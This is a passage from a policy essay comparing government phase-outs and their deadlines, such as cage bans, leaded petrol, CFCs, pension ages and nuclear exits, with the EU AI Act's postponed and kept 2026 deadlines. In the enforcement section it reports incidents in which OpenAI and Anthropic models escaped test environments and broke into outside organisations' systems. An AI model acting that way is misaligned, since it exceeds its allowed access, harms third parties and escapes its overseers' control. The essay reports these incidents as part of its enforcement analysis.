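The EU adopted its deforestation regulation in May 2023 and gave larger companies until 30 December 2024 to comply, about 19 months, and smaller ones another six months. Anyone selling beef, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya, wood or many products made from them would have to show that the goods did not come from land deforested after 2020. Importers would pay for the checks, and farmers abroad would have to supply the coordinates of their plots.

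In October 2024 the Commission proposed delaying the EU Deforestation Regulation by a year, and Parliament and the member states adopted the delay that December, weeks before the rules were due to apply. A year later they postponed the start again, to 30 December 2026 for larger companies and mid-2027 for the smallest. Both times they used the ordinary legislative procedure.

The Commission's main reason for the second delay was that its computer system might not cope with the number of declarations. Before the first delay, companies had complained that official guidance was late, and governments from Brazil to Indonesia had warned that small farmers would lose access to the European market. Some of these problems were real, but the Commission was responsible for the guidance and the computer system. As with the AI Act's missing standards, the Commission's unreadiness was a reason to delay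 the rule, but not evidence against it.

The EU also delayed its rules on where battery makers get their raw materials. The Commission missed its February 2025 deadline for publishing guidelines, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Green Deal Simplification Tracker*, and the EU postponed the duty itself by two years.

The deforestation delays fit time inconsistency better than a change of government, although the Parliament elected in 2024 was also less supportive of environmental laws. They differ from the flood plain example in that much of the industry had prepared. Nestlé and Ferrero were among the companies that asked the EU not to postpone the rules a second time, because they had already paid to trace their supplies.

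## Phase-outs in other sectors that were kept, and what set them apart

Egg farmers helped to save an earlier EU deadline, although Nestlé and Ferrero, in a similar position, could not save the deforestation deadline. In 1999 the EU decided to ban the small, bare cages in which most of its hens lived, starting on 1 January 2012. When some governments tried to delay the ban, others replied that a delay would be unfair to farmers who had already replaced their cages, and the EU kept the date.

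Governments kept or tightened four of the limits discussed here, including the cage ban. They abandoned two others, on nuclear power and light bulbs, and later restored them.

### The EU's ban on battery cages

The ban still allowed farmers to use cages that gave each hen at least 750 square centimetres, a little more than a sheet of A4 paper, and a nest, litter and a perch. Farmers could no longer install old-type cages from 2003, so much of the old equipment could wear out before the deadline.

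Poland, which had joined the EU only in 2004, asked in February 2010 for a five-year extension of the battery cage deadline. The responsible commissioner, John Dalli, refused and suggested using EU farm funds to pay for new cages (The Poultry Site, *Ag Council Rejects Call to Extend Battery Cage Deadline*, 2010). That December the European Parliament voted 459 to 32 against any delay, partly because a delay would penalise producers who had already invested (European Parliament, *Resolution on the EU laying hens industry*, 2010). Another attempt failed in February 2011, when Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands joined Britain in opposing it (UK government, *UK action sees off battery cage delay*, 2011).

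Dalli's refusal mattered because an amendment to an EU law normally has to start with a Commission proposal. The Commission itself proposed the delays to the deforestation regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules.

In April 2011, more than a third of the EU's laying hens still lived in cages that would soon be illegal (eFeedLink, *Thirteen EU countries face possible cage ban charges*, 2012). By January 2012 the figure was about 46 million out of 363 million, or 13%, according to Commission numbers quoted by Compassion in World Farming (2012), an animal welfare group. If the two counts are comparable, many farmers converted once they had little hope of a delay.

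The Commission then began legal action against 13 member states (European Commission, *Commission urges 13 Member States to implement ban on laying hen cages*, 2012). They included France, Spain and the Netherlands, which had all opposed a delay the year before. Only Greece and Italy were still breaking the rule when the Commission took them to court, according to Poultry World's *EU*. The court ruled against Italy in May 2014 (ANSA, 2014) and against Greece later that year. Greece had to pay legal costs but no fine, WATTAgNet reported.

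Willmott and Simpson (2012), two members of the European Parliament, complained in *Enforcement of animal welfare directives* that British producers, who had reportedly spent over £400 million to comply on time, faced unfair competition from illegal eggs. The European Court of Auditors noted in 2018 that the Commission considered the ban effectively implemented, though enforcement had taken a long time because so many countries were involved. The law took effect on the original date, but some countries complied a year or two late.

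### Leaded petrol in the United States

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to make engines run better. Lead damages children's brains and ruins catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. Carmakers started fitting these converters to most new cars in 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to limit the average lead content of petrol from that year but postponed the limits until 1979 (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*).

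The rules nearly failed again in August 1981, when the Reagan White House announced a review of them. Most refiners wanted them gone. But in October 1982 the EPA made them stricter, and by then many refiners had come to oppose deregulation, as Loeb describes in *Leading the Charge*.

The large refiners had changed their minds because they had already bought the equipment to make petrol with less lead. Scrapping the rules would have helped rivals that had not bought it, so the large refiners had an interest in keeping the rules and ending the exemptions for small refineries. The small refineries were also losing political influence. Federal price and allocation controls had favoured them during the 1970s, and when those controls ended in 1981, the number of refineries fell from 324 to roughly its 1973 level of 268 within two years. Public opinion was against deregulation, and new evidence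 from the Centers for Disease Control made the health risks look worse.

Some small refineries could not comply in time, so from late 1982 the EPA let refineries trade lead allowances. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon and two refineries each make 100 million gallons. One uses 0.8 grams per gallon, so it can sell 30 million grams of allowances. The other buys them and can use 1.4 grams per gallon, which keeps the average at 1.1. Trading let refineries that invested early earn money straight away, and it gave small refineries more time to comply. In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save unused allowances for later years, and they saved 10.6 billion grams.

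The EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol to 0.5 grams in mid-1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986, having proposed the final cut only in August 1984. It estimated that the 0.1 gram limit would cost $608 million in 1986. Savings on vehicle maintenance came to about $900 million, before counting any health benefits. The United States banned lead in petrol for road vehicles in 1996, when hardly any was left.

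Under the trading scheme, hundreds of service stations that mixed alcohol into leaded petrol qualified as refineries and earned allowances they could sell. By early 1986 about 600 of them were sending the EPA reports, many full of errors, which slowed enforcement.

The car market also helped the rules, because drivers were replacing old cars with ones that could not use leaded petrol. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that limits on refineries caused only 36% of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988. A rule that speeds up a change already under way is probably easier to keep than one that has to start the change.

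### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption at its 1986 level in 1989, then halve it by 1998. The US history *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* explains that governments agreed in 1990 to end consumption by 2000. In 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

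Bad news about the ozone layer explains much of the tightening. British scientists had reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were the likely cause and found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. Later that month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them.

Some users of CFCs found cheaper alternatives, such as different propellants for spray cans. DuPont and its competitors were developing substitutes that they could sell at higher prices, so they stood to gain from a phase-out if nobody could undercut them with cheap CFCs. The Montreal Protocol reduced that risk by banning trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out would have lost suppliers or customers, so the advantage of free-riding shrank as more countries joined.

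Poorer countries also received money through a Multilateral Fund, which was set up in 1990 and covers their extra costs of complying. The fund had provided more than $3 billion by 2014, according to a UN Environment Programme meeting report.

Governments could also tighten the schedule without going back to their parliaments each time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) explains that "adjustments" enter into force automatically, while amendments need ratification. Adjustments change the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt one, and it binds every party. The same procedure could be used to relax the limits, but in practice the science and the producers' interests both favoured stricter ones.

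The record isn't perfect. Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005, but American strawberry growers obtained exemptions for about another decade. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

### Two pension ages

In 1983, when Social Security was within months of being unable to pay full benefits, Congress passed a rescue law that raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. The first increase took effect almost 17 years later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Retirement Age* (2022), the age rose by two months for each birth year from 1938, stayed at 66 for people born between 1943 and 1954, then rose again until it reached 67 for everyone born in 1960 or later. When the first increase was due, the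 Social Security Administration's *Congressionally Mandated Changes to Retirement Benefits Set to Take Effect in 2000* (1999) put the number of workers affected at 150 million. By then both the presidency and Congress had changed hands, but Congress left the schedule alone.

Canada's cancelled increase is a good comparison for the American one. Both countries legislated to raise the age from 65 to 67, gave more than ten years' notice, phased the change in and spared people close to retirement. No organised group in either country stood to gain from the increase. These features cannot explain why only the American increase survived.

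Several differences might explain why the United States kept its increase in the pension age and Canada did not. The Canadian government acted alone, so the opposition could promise to restore the earlier pension age. In the United States, the leaders of both parties had endorsed the rescue package. The increase in the pension age was not in the original package, but it passed in the same law, and neither party could easily blame the other for it. Repeal was also harder in the United States, where more political actors can block a change in the law.

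The two countries also fund their pensions differently. American pensions depend on a trust fund whose forecasts already included the savings from the higher pension age, so cancelling the increase would have created a visible shortfall. Canada pays its basic pension out of general taxation, and its budget officer had found the old eligibility age affordable.

The American loss was also harder to see. Workers could still claim a reduced pension at 62. Someone entitled to $1,000 a month at the full pension age would have received $800 at 62 under the old rules and receives $700 under the new ones, 12.5% less. Canada's basic pension has no early option, so people would have gone two more years without it.

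The comparison has only one country on each side, and the two differ in at least four ways, so it cannot show which difference mattered most. The American law may have survived because of the crisis that produced it. If so, another government could not get the same result by copying the schedule.

### Germany's nuclear exit

In 2002 Germany passed a law to close its nuclear power stations. It capped how much more electricity each station could produce, based on an average lifetime of 32 years. According to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, the decision did not rest on a lasting political consensus. In 2010 a new government under Angela Merkel extended the lifetimes of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by 14 (Clean Energy Wire).

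Three months after the extension became law, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel's government took the oldest reactors offline within days, and on 30 June 2011 parliament voted to cancel the extension and make 2022 the final year. The accident provided new information, though mostly about a hazard Germany does not face, and it came just before important state elections. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis.

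The 2010 change fits the political reversal explanation well, but in 2011 the same chancellor changed her own policy. Because of these two changes, the government agreed in 2021 to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion, partly for investments they had made because they expected the extension to last.

Germany's nuclear exit has since outlasted another change of government. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who regrets the exit, called it "irreversible" (El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear es* (2026)). His Social Democratic coalition partners oppose a return to nuclear power, and without them he would need the votes of the far-right party, which he has ruled out working with (*Merz*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR). Former plant managers said in June that a restart was technically feasible (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart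 of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). But the last three reactors are being dismantled (the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026)), and a restart presumably gets more expensive as the work goes on.

### The American light-bulb standard

A 2007 law signed by President George W. Bush required ordinary light bulbs to become more efficient in two stages. In the first, from 2012 to 2014, new bulbs had to use roughly a quarter less electricity. Congress soon barred the Energy Department from spending money to enforce the requirement, but the large manufacturers had already changed their production lines and mostly complied.

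For the second stage, the department was supposed to write a stricter standard by January 2017. If it failed, the law would, from 2020, ban bulbs that gave less than 45 lumens of light per watt. An old-fashioned bulb gives about 15. Inaction by the department would therefore bring about a strict rule, the reverse of deadlock's usual effect.

The department missed the deadline, partly because Congress had restricted its funding for this work too. In 2019, however, the Trump administration concluded that the conditions for the ban had not been met, and narrowed the range of bulbs covered. The Biden administration reversed both decisions in 2022 and began full enforcement in August 2023. By then LED bulbs were cheap and easy to find, so manufacturers and shoppers could adapt to the rule much more easily than in 2007. The automatic ban was well designed, but it still depended on the department's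 interpretation of when it applied.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these six cases with the eight from the previous section. Notice runs from adoption to the start of the limit named.

| Case | Outcome | Years of notice | Who pays | Substitute at the date? | Rises in steps? | Legal level | Who gains early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Tightened | 2 to the freeze, 11 to the halving | Few producers, many users | Mostly | Yes | Treaty | Makers of substitutes |
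| US leaded petrol, 1985 cuts | Kept | Under 1 | About 250 refineries | Yes | Yes | Agency rule | Refiners with allowances to sell |
| EU cage ban | Kept, late compliance | 12 | Many farms | Yes | Partly | EU directive | Few |
| US pension age | Kept | 17 | 150 million workers | Reduced pension at 62 | Yes | Statute | Nobody |
| German nuclear exit | Restored | About 20 to the last closure | Four utilities | Yes, at a cost | Yes | Statute | Wind and solar firms |
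| US light bulbs | Restored | 12 to the second stage | Few makers, most households | Yes | Yes | Statute and agency decisions | LED makers |
| California's 1990 quotas | Diluted | 7 | Seven carmakers | No | Yes | State agency rule | Few |
| Cadillac tax | Repealed | 8 | Many employers and workers | Cheaper plans | No | Statute | Nobody |
| Canada's pension age | Cancelled | 11 | Millions of workers | No early pension | Yes | Statute | Nobody |
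| Britain's 2030 car date | Moved, later restored | 9 | Carmakers and buyers | Yes, at a higher price | No, but separate quotas do | Announcement | Charging firms |
| California's 2035 car rule | Blocked | 3 to the first quota | Carmakers and buyers | Yes | Yes | State rule with federal permission | Electric carmakers |
| New Zealand's tobacco ban | Repealed | 4 | Tobacco firms and shops | Vaping | Yes, by birth year | Statute | Nobody |
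| EU's 2035 car limit | Being weakened | 12 | Carmakers and buyers | Yes | Yes | EU regulation | Electric carmakers |
| EU deforestation rules | Postponed twice | 1.6 | Many importers and farmers | Partly | No | EU regulation | Few |

No column in the table separates the limits that governments kept from those they did not. Notice ranged from under a year to 17 years for the limits that were kept, and from about a year and a half to 12 years for the others. An American agency's rule on petrol survived even though the agency could have withdrawn it, while a tax passed by Congress did not survive. The number of people affected does not predict the outcome either, since the rise in the American pension age was kept and affected more people than almost anything else in the table.

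A rule seems more likely to fail when there is no substitute for what it phases out. California's first quotas came before good batteries, and Canadians had no early pension to fall back on. But most of the other failed rules had a workable substitute, so having one is not enough to ensure that a rule is kept.

The column on early gains also doesn't fully separate the rules that were kept from those that failed, because electric carmakers and charging firms gained from rules that failed. In the petrol case, the companies that had invested were large members of the regulated industry, and a rollback would have helped their direct competitors. Egg producers who had converted were in a similar position. Established companies like these may have more influence than new entrants such as charging firms, although Nestlé and Ferrero are also large and still lost.

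Worsening evidence seems at least as important as most of the factors in the table, which omits it. The 1988 findings on ozone loss, the studies of lead in children and the Fukushima accident all came after governments had adopted a limit, and governments responded by tightening or restoring it. None of the failed cases had a comparable shock, and legislators can't arrange for one.

### How far to trust the comparison

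These cases are well known because of how they ended, so they aren't a random sample of phase-outs. With so few of them, patterns can easily appear by chance. If we leave out the two restored cases and count the cage ban as rising in steps because of its 2003 rule on new cages, all four limits that governments kept rose in steps, compared with five of the eight others. Even if steps made no difference, there would be about a 25% chance that all four kept limits were among the nine stepped ones.

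Searching through many features makes this worse. If a feature is present in six of the twelve cases and has no effect, there is a 3% chance that all four kept limits share it. Someone who checked 20 such independent features would have a 46% chance of finding at least one that all four shared. The role of worsening evidence could be such a coincidence, since it only stands out once the outcomes are known.

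The result also depends on what counts as "kept". If every deadline had to hold and everyone had to comply on the day, the cage ban would fail, and so would the leaded petrol phase-out, which was delayed by four years in the 1970s. The American pension age might be the only clear success. If a limit only had to bind eventually, the airbag rule that began five years late would also count, and perhaps the deforestation regulation if it starts on 30 December 2026. Britain's 2030 date could count as restored, although its sales quotas are under review.

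A large sample of phase-outs would help, and researchers have begun to collect one. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom reviewed 868 academic publications on phase-outs. *The rise of phase-out as a critical decarbonisation approach* (Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the research on phase-outs in climate policy. *Coal transitions—part 1* (2021) reviewed case studies of coal and found the evidence scattered across different fields. Researchers do not appear to have published a figure for the share of phase-outs that governments complete, postpone or reverse.

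*Decline by design* (Newell, Trencher and colleagues, 2025) has the most promising dataset, covering 233 policies for reducing the use of carbon-intensive products and activities in ten high-emitting industrialised countries. Policies that were stricter, faster and wider in geographic reach had higher estimated effects on emissions. But these estimates don't show whether the policies lasted, and strict policies may also attract more opposition.

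Past cases can mislead even when the facts are right. Kerr and Winskel (2022) warn in *Have we been here before?* that reasoning from earlier phase-outs tends to be "partial and anecdotal". They were writing about home heating, and AI has even less in common with the hen and petrol cases than heating does. Refiners could measure the lead in a gallon, and lead did not change while the EPA was regulating it.

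Another problem is that governments choose what to promise. Jessica Jewell and colleagues found in 2019 that the countries pledging to phase out coal power tended to be those that used little coal and had old power stations. Britain promised in 2015 to stop burning coal for electricity by 2025, and later brought the deadline forward to October 2024. By 2023 coal supplied only about 1% of its electricity, and it met the deadline when its last coal plant closed in September 2024. A high completion rate among pledges like these would be weak evidence of how governments behave when keeping a promise is expensive.

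## The European Union's AI Act: one deadline moved, another kept

The phase-outs above come from different countries, industries and decades, so many things could explain why one deadline held and another slipped. The AI Act allows a narrower comparison, because the same institutions could have moved either of two deadlines set for the same day. On 2 August 2026, the EU was due to start applying its duties on most high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The institutions postponed the high-risk duties but kept the original date for the enforcement powers.

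### The timetable before and after

The change came in the AI Omnibus (an omnibus is an EU law that amends several others). It sets separate dates for two kinds of high-risk system. Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, had been due to comply in August 2026. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, had been due to comply in August 2027 and now has until August 2028.

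| Rule | Original date | Date now | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Same | Kept |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same | Kept |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Same | Kept |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Same | Kept |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Postponed four months |
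| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Added |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed 12 months |

### How the high-risk deadline moved

Late technical standards were the best argument for a delay. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company can follow one to show that a high-risk system complies. The Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the work fell well behind. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) names the standards as one cause of the postponement.

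Industry had asked for a longer and broader delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, urged the Commission to pause for two years both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to begin within weeks. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. The US government was also pressing the Commission, and its mission to the EU had written that April to object to the code of practice for general-purpose models.

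On 19 November 2025, four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* reports that the Commission acted under pressure from the United States, among others, but insisted that the changes were minor. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird, quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), pointed out that the omnibus procedure skipped the usual impact assessment and consultation. She thought members of the European Parliament might be reluctant to reopen a law they had recently passed.

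Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and to products twelve months after. If that confirmation never came, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers removed the confirmation requirement and kept the two fixed dates to provide predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

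Under the Commission's version, the stand-alone rules could have come into force in mid-2027 if the standards had been ready by the end of 2026. The fixed dates rule out that early start, but companies know when to be ready, and nobody can delay the rules by lobbying the Commission to put off declaring the standards adequate.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

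Most of those abstentions came from three groups to the right of the centre-right EPP, which supplied 135 of them, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. French members were a special case, with 57 abstaining and only seven in favour. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French members of the liberal and socialist groups largely withheld their support. The Left was the only group to vote mostly against.

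Political reversal is a poor explanation for the delay. The four groups that had carried the original Act in 2024 (the EPP, the Socialists, the liberals and the Greens) cast 373 of the 423 votes for postponing part of it. Parliament had moved to the right since then, but the delay would have passed comfortably if only those four groups had voted. The Commission also had the same president as when the Act passed.

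The Council gave its approval on 29 June, without debate, at a meeting of employment and health ministers. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record no government voting against or abstaining, although they name the dissenters on other laws adopted that day. Belgium and Greece attached complaints about the extra time for marking AI content, but neither objected to the delay for high-risk systems.

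By the time Parliament voted, the delay would have been hard to refuse. The original date was 47 days away and the standards were still missing. The Commission's proposal had also given companies a reason to wait. In the earlier example, a company prepares only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 37.5%, and few companies could have put it that high after November 2025. Lawmakers who disliked the delay therefore had to choose between accepting it and enforcing the rules against firms that had reasonably expected a postponement.

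### What lawmakers tightened

The same law bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Orrick explains that the ban covers both tools built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because their makers left out reasonable safeguards. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images connected with its Grok chatbot appeared on the platform (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Within months, lawmakers added the ban to the omnibus, though the Commission had not proposed it, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. Belgium told the other governments that its agreement to the whole package was "contingent" on the ban.

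Lawmakers also undid some of the loosening the Commission had proposed. Providers who decide their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in an EU database, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Commission wanted to give existing systems six months to start marking AI content, but the final text gave them four.

Other changes, by contrast, loosened the Act. Machinery makers will follow safety rules under their own sector's law instead of applying the AI Act directly, and some concessions for small firms now extend to companies with up to 749 employees.

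### The deadline that held

The rules for general-purpose models have two tiers. Commission guidelines apply the basic duties to models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission can change, must also deal with risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control.

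Independent experts convened by the Commission drafted a voluntary code of practice that gives companies one way to demonstrate compliance. Companies must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

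In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, recalls supervision as very cooperative in the year before the Commission could impose fines. Companies could ask what the rules meant before a mistake could lead to a fine.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules alone, whereas the high-risk rules depend mainly on national authorities in 27 countries. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. A single office is easier to prepare, though this one is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts supports the office (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency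 rules*).

Few companies build models in the upper tier, and several of the roughly 30 models in it by April 2025 came from the same developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, argued that such a small office should focus on the providers of the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

### Enforcement since August 2026

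According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them as sent by the 26th.) One set of questions, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release.

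The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. That is a poor result for a duty that had applied for a year. Some of those companies may not have been in breach, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

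The office soon faced a harder case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before telling the public, according to officials quoted in a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

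Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

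Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research activities and the models were being tested when they broke out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter, who described one possible argument that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. The same people expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

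The Commission had announced no fine under these rules by 5 December 2026, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners and researchers have already asked EU leaders to back every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties still depend largely on what developers declare about themselves.

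### Why one date moved and the other did not

Readiness explains part of the difference. In August 2026 the model rules had a finished code of practice, while the high-risk rules still lacked standards. But the code had also been late. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, and it came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission still kept the start date. It could hurry a drafting process that it organised itself, whereas standards bodies need agreement among many national members and companies. Lawmakers knew in 2024 that the high-risk deadline depended on these bodies, which made it riskier from the start.

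The number of companies affected is harder to interpret. High-risk duties affect banks, manufacturers, employers and software firms across Europe, so every government heard from some of them. The model rules affect far fewer companies. A small group of rich companies should find it easier to organise against a rule than thousands of scattered ones, yet the companies subject to the model rules did not get a delay.

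The developers' nationality may matter more than their number. Most of the largest are American, and European governments presumably worry more about costs to their own firms. Most had also signed the code, so they had less to gain from a delay than Meta, which had not signed. Refiners that had already paid to remove lead from petrol were in a similar position.

Lobbying helps to explain why the Commission reopened the timetable, but it does not easily explain which deadline moved. The companies that lobbied for a delay wanted both sets of rules postponed. American pressure was, if anything, stronger against the rules whose deadline was kept. President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" in July 2026, after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, but the Commission's new powers over American AI developers still began on time.

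Public alarm about advanced models came too late to explain why the deadline was kept. The Commission had already left the enforcement date out of its proposal in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval in June 2026, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The alarm probably helps explain how quickly the AI Office used its powers afterwards. Public alarm as an explanation also fits the ban on sexual deepfakes, which came a few months after a scandal.

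The most convincing explanation is that the second date was much less disruptive to keep. Starting the high-risk duties on time could have forced useful products off the market, or left thousands of companies in breach of rules they did not know how to follow. Starting the Commission's powers required nothing new from developers that day, because the duties they enforce had already applied for a year. The Commission could begin by sending letters and decide later how strictly to enforce them. But with only one date moved and one kept, nobody can tell whether this or another difference between the two sets of rules explains the outcome.

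The EU also deserves only limited credit for keeping the date, because it gave up little by doing so. Deciding whether to fine a large American developer will be harder for the Commission, which wants good relations with Washington.

### Orderly implementation or retreat

Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the omnibus through Parliament, said it extended some timelines for legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture" (European Parliament's *AI Act*). On this view, the duties are intact and will work better once companies have standards to follow. Enforcing vague duties in August 2026 might have created a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

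Critics see the Omnibus as a retreat. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other rights groups, calls it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, warns that it leaves room for further deregulation. Wójtowicz (2026), in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, sees it as part of a broader turn in EU economic policy that began with two reports, which the Commission took as evidence that regulation was costing business too much.

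Some of the omnibus's supporters describe it in similar terms. Arba Kokalari, the other member in charge of the file, told Parliament that lawmakers were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. Her aim was to keep technology companies in Europe, which is legitimate but unrelated to whether the standards were ready.

The postponement looks mostly like orderly implementation. It could plausibly pass the earlier test of whether the original lawmakers would have made the same change had they known the new facts, because the 2024 timetable assumed that standards would exist, and they did not. Other parts of the omnibus do worse on that test and look more like a retreat, because missing standards are no reason to take machinery out of the Act's direct reach or to narrow the definition of a safety component. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for those changes, such as avoiding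 duplicate rules, but they already knew about the overlaps when they passed the Act.

### Will the new dates hold?

The next European Parliament election is in 2029, after both new dates, so the politicians who decide whether to keep the dates will mostly be those who set them. The main danger is therefore time inconsistency.

The clearest sign will be whether the Commission has formally recognised the main standards by the middle of 2027, which would give companies several months to apply them before December. The omnibus also requires the Commission to request unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws. These should eventually save companies work, but they have to be written before August 2028.

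The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk rules fit together with product laws. When the Council adopted the omnibus, the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" and warned that this deadline could jeopardise the quality of the guidelines. It also objected to a 2 August 2027 deadline for legal acts limiting overlapping duties, mainly because it wanted to be able to adopt more of them later. Late guidelines would be a bad sign for the August 2028 date, since unfinished guidance was one of the complaints that preceded the first delay to the deforestation rules.

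There are also some signs of preparation. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027, with comments open until mid-January. Those users can therefore start preparing from the draft a year ahead.

The last postponement took 222 days from the Commission's proposal to the Council's vote. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a new one by around late April 2027 to move the December 2027 date in time. If it has proposed nothing by the summer, the date is more likely to hold, but a delay would still be possible, because the EU passed its first delay to the deforestation rules in under three months.

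If many companies put off preparing in 2027 because they expect another extension, or rush to sell systems early so that Article 111 exempts them from the rules, the Commission will again face an industry that is not ready. The Commission could discourage waiting by stating early which duties it will insist on even if some standards are late.

A second delay would also help settle the argument about the first if the standards are ready by late 2027, because it would show that the critics were right about the EU's motives. If the standards are still missing, both sides could repeat their arguments from 2026.

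## The United States: federal reversals and state laws

The politicians who postponed the EU's high-risk rules were largely the same ones who had adopted them. In the United States, a new administration stopped both of its predecessor's main compute-based limits within four months of taking office. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so most binding American thresholds for AI developers are now in state laws. States have kept some of their dates and moved others, and Congress could still override them.

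### The 10^26 reporting rule

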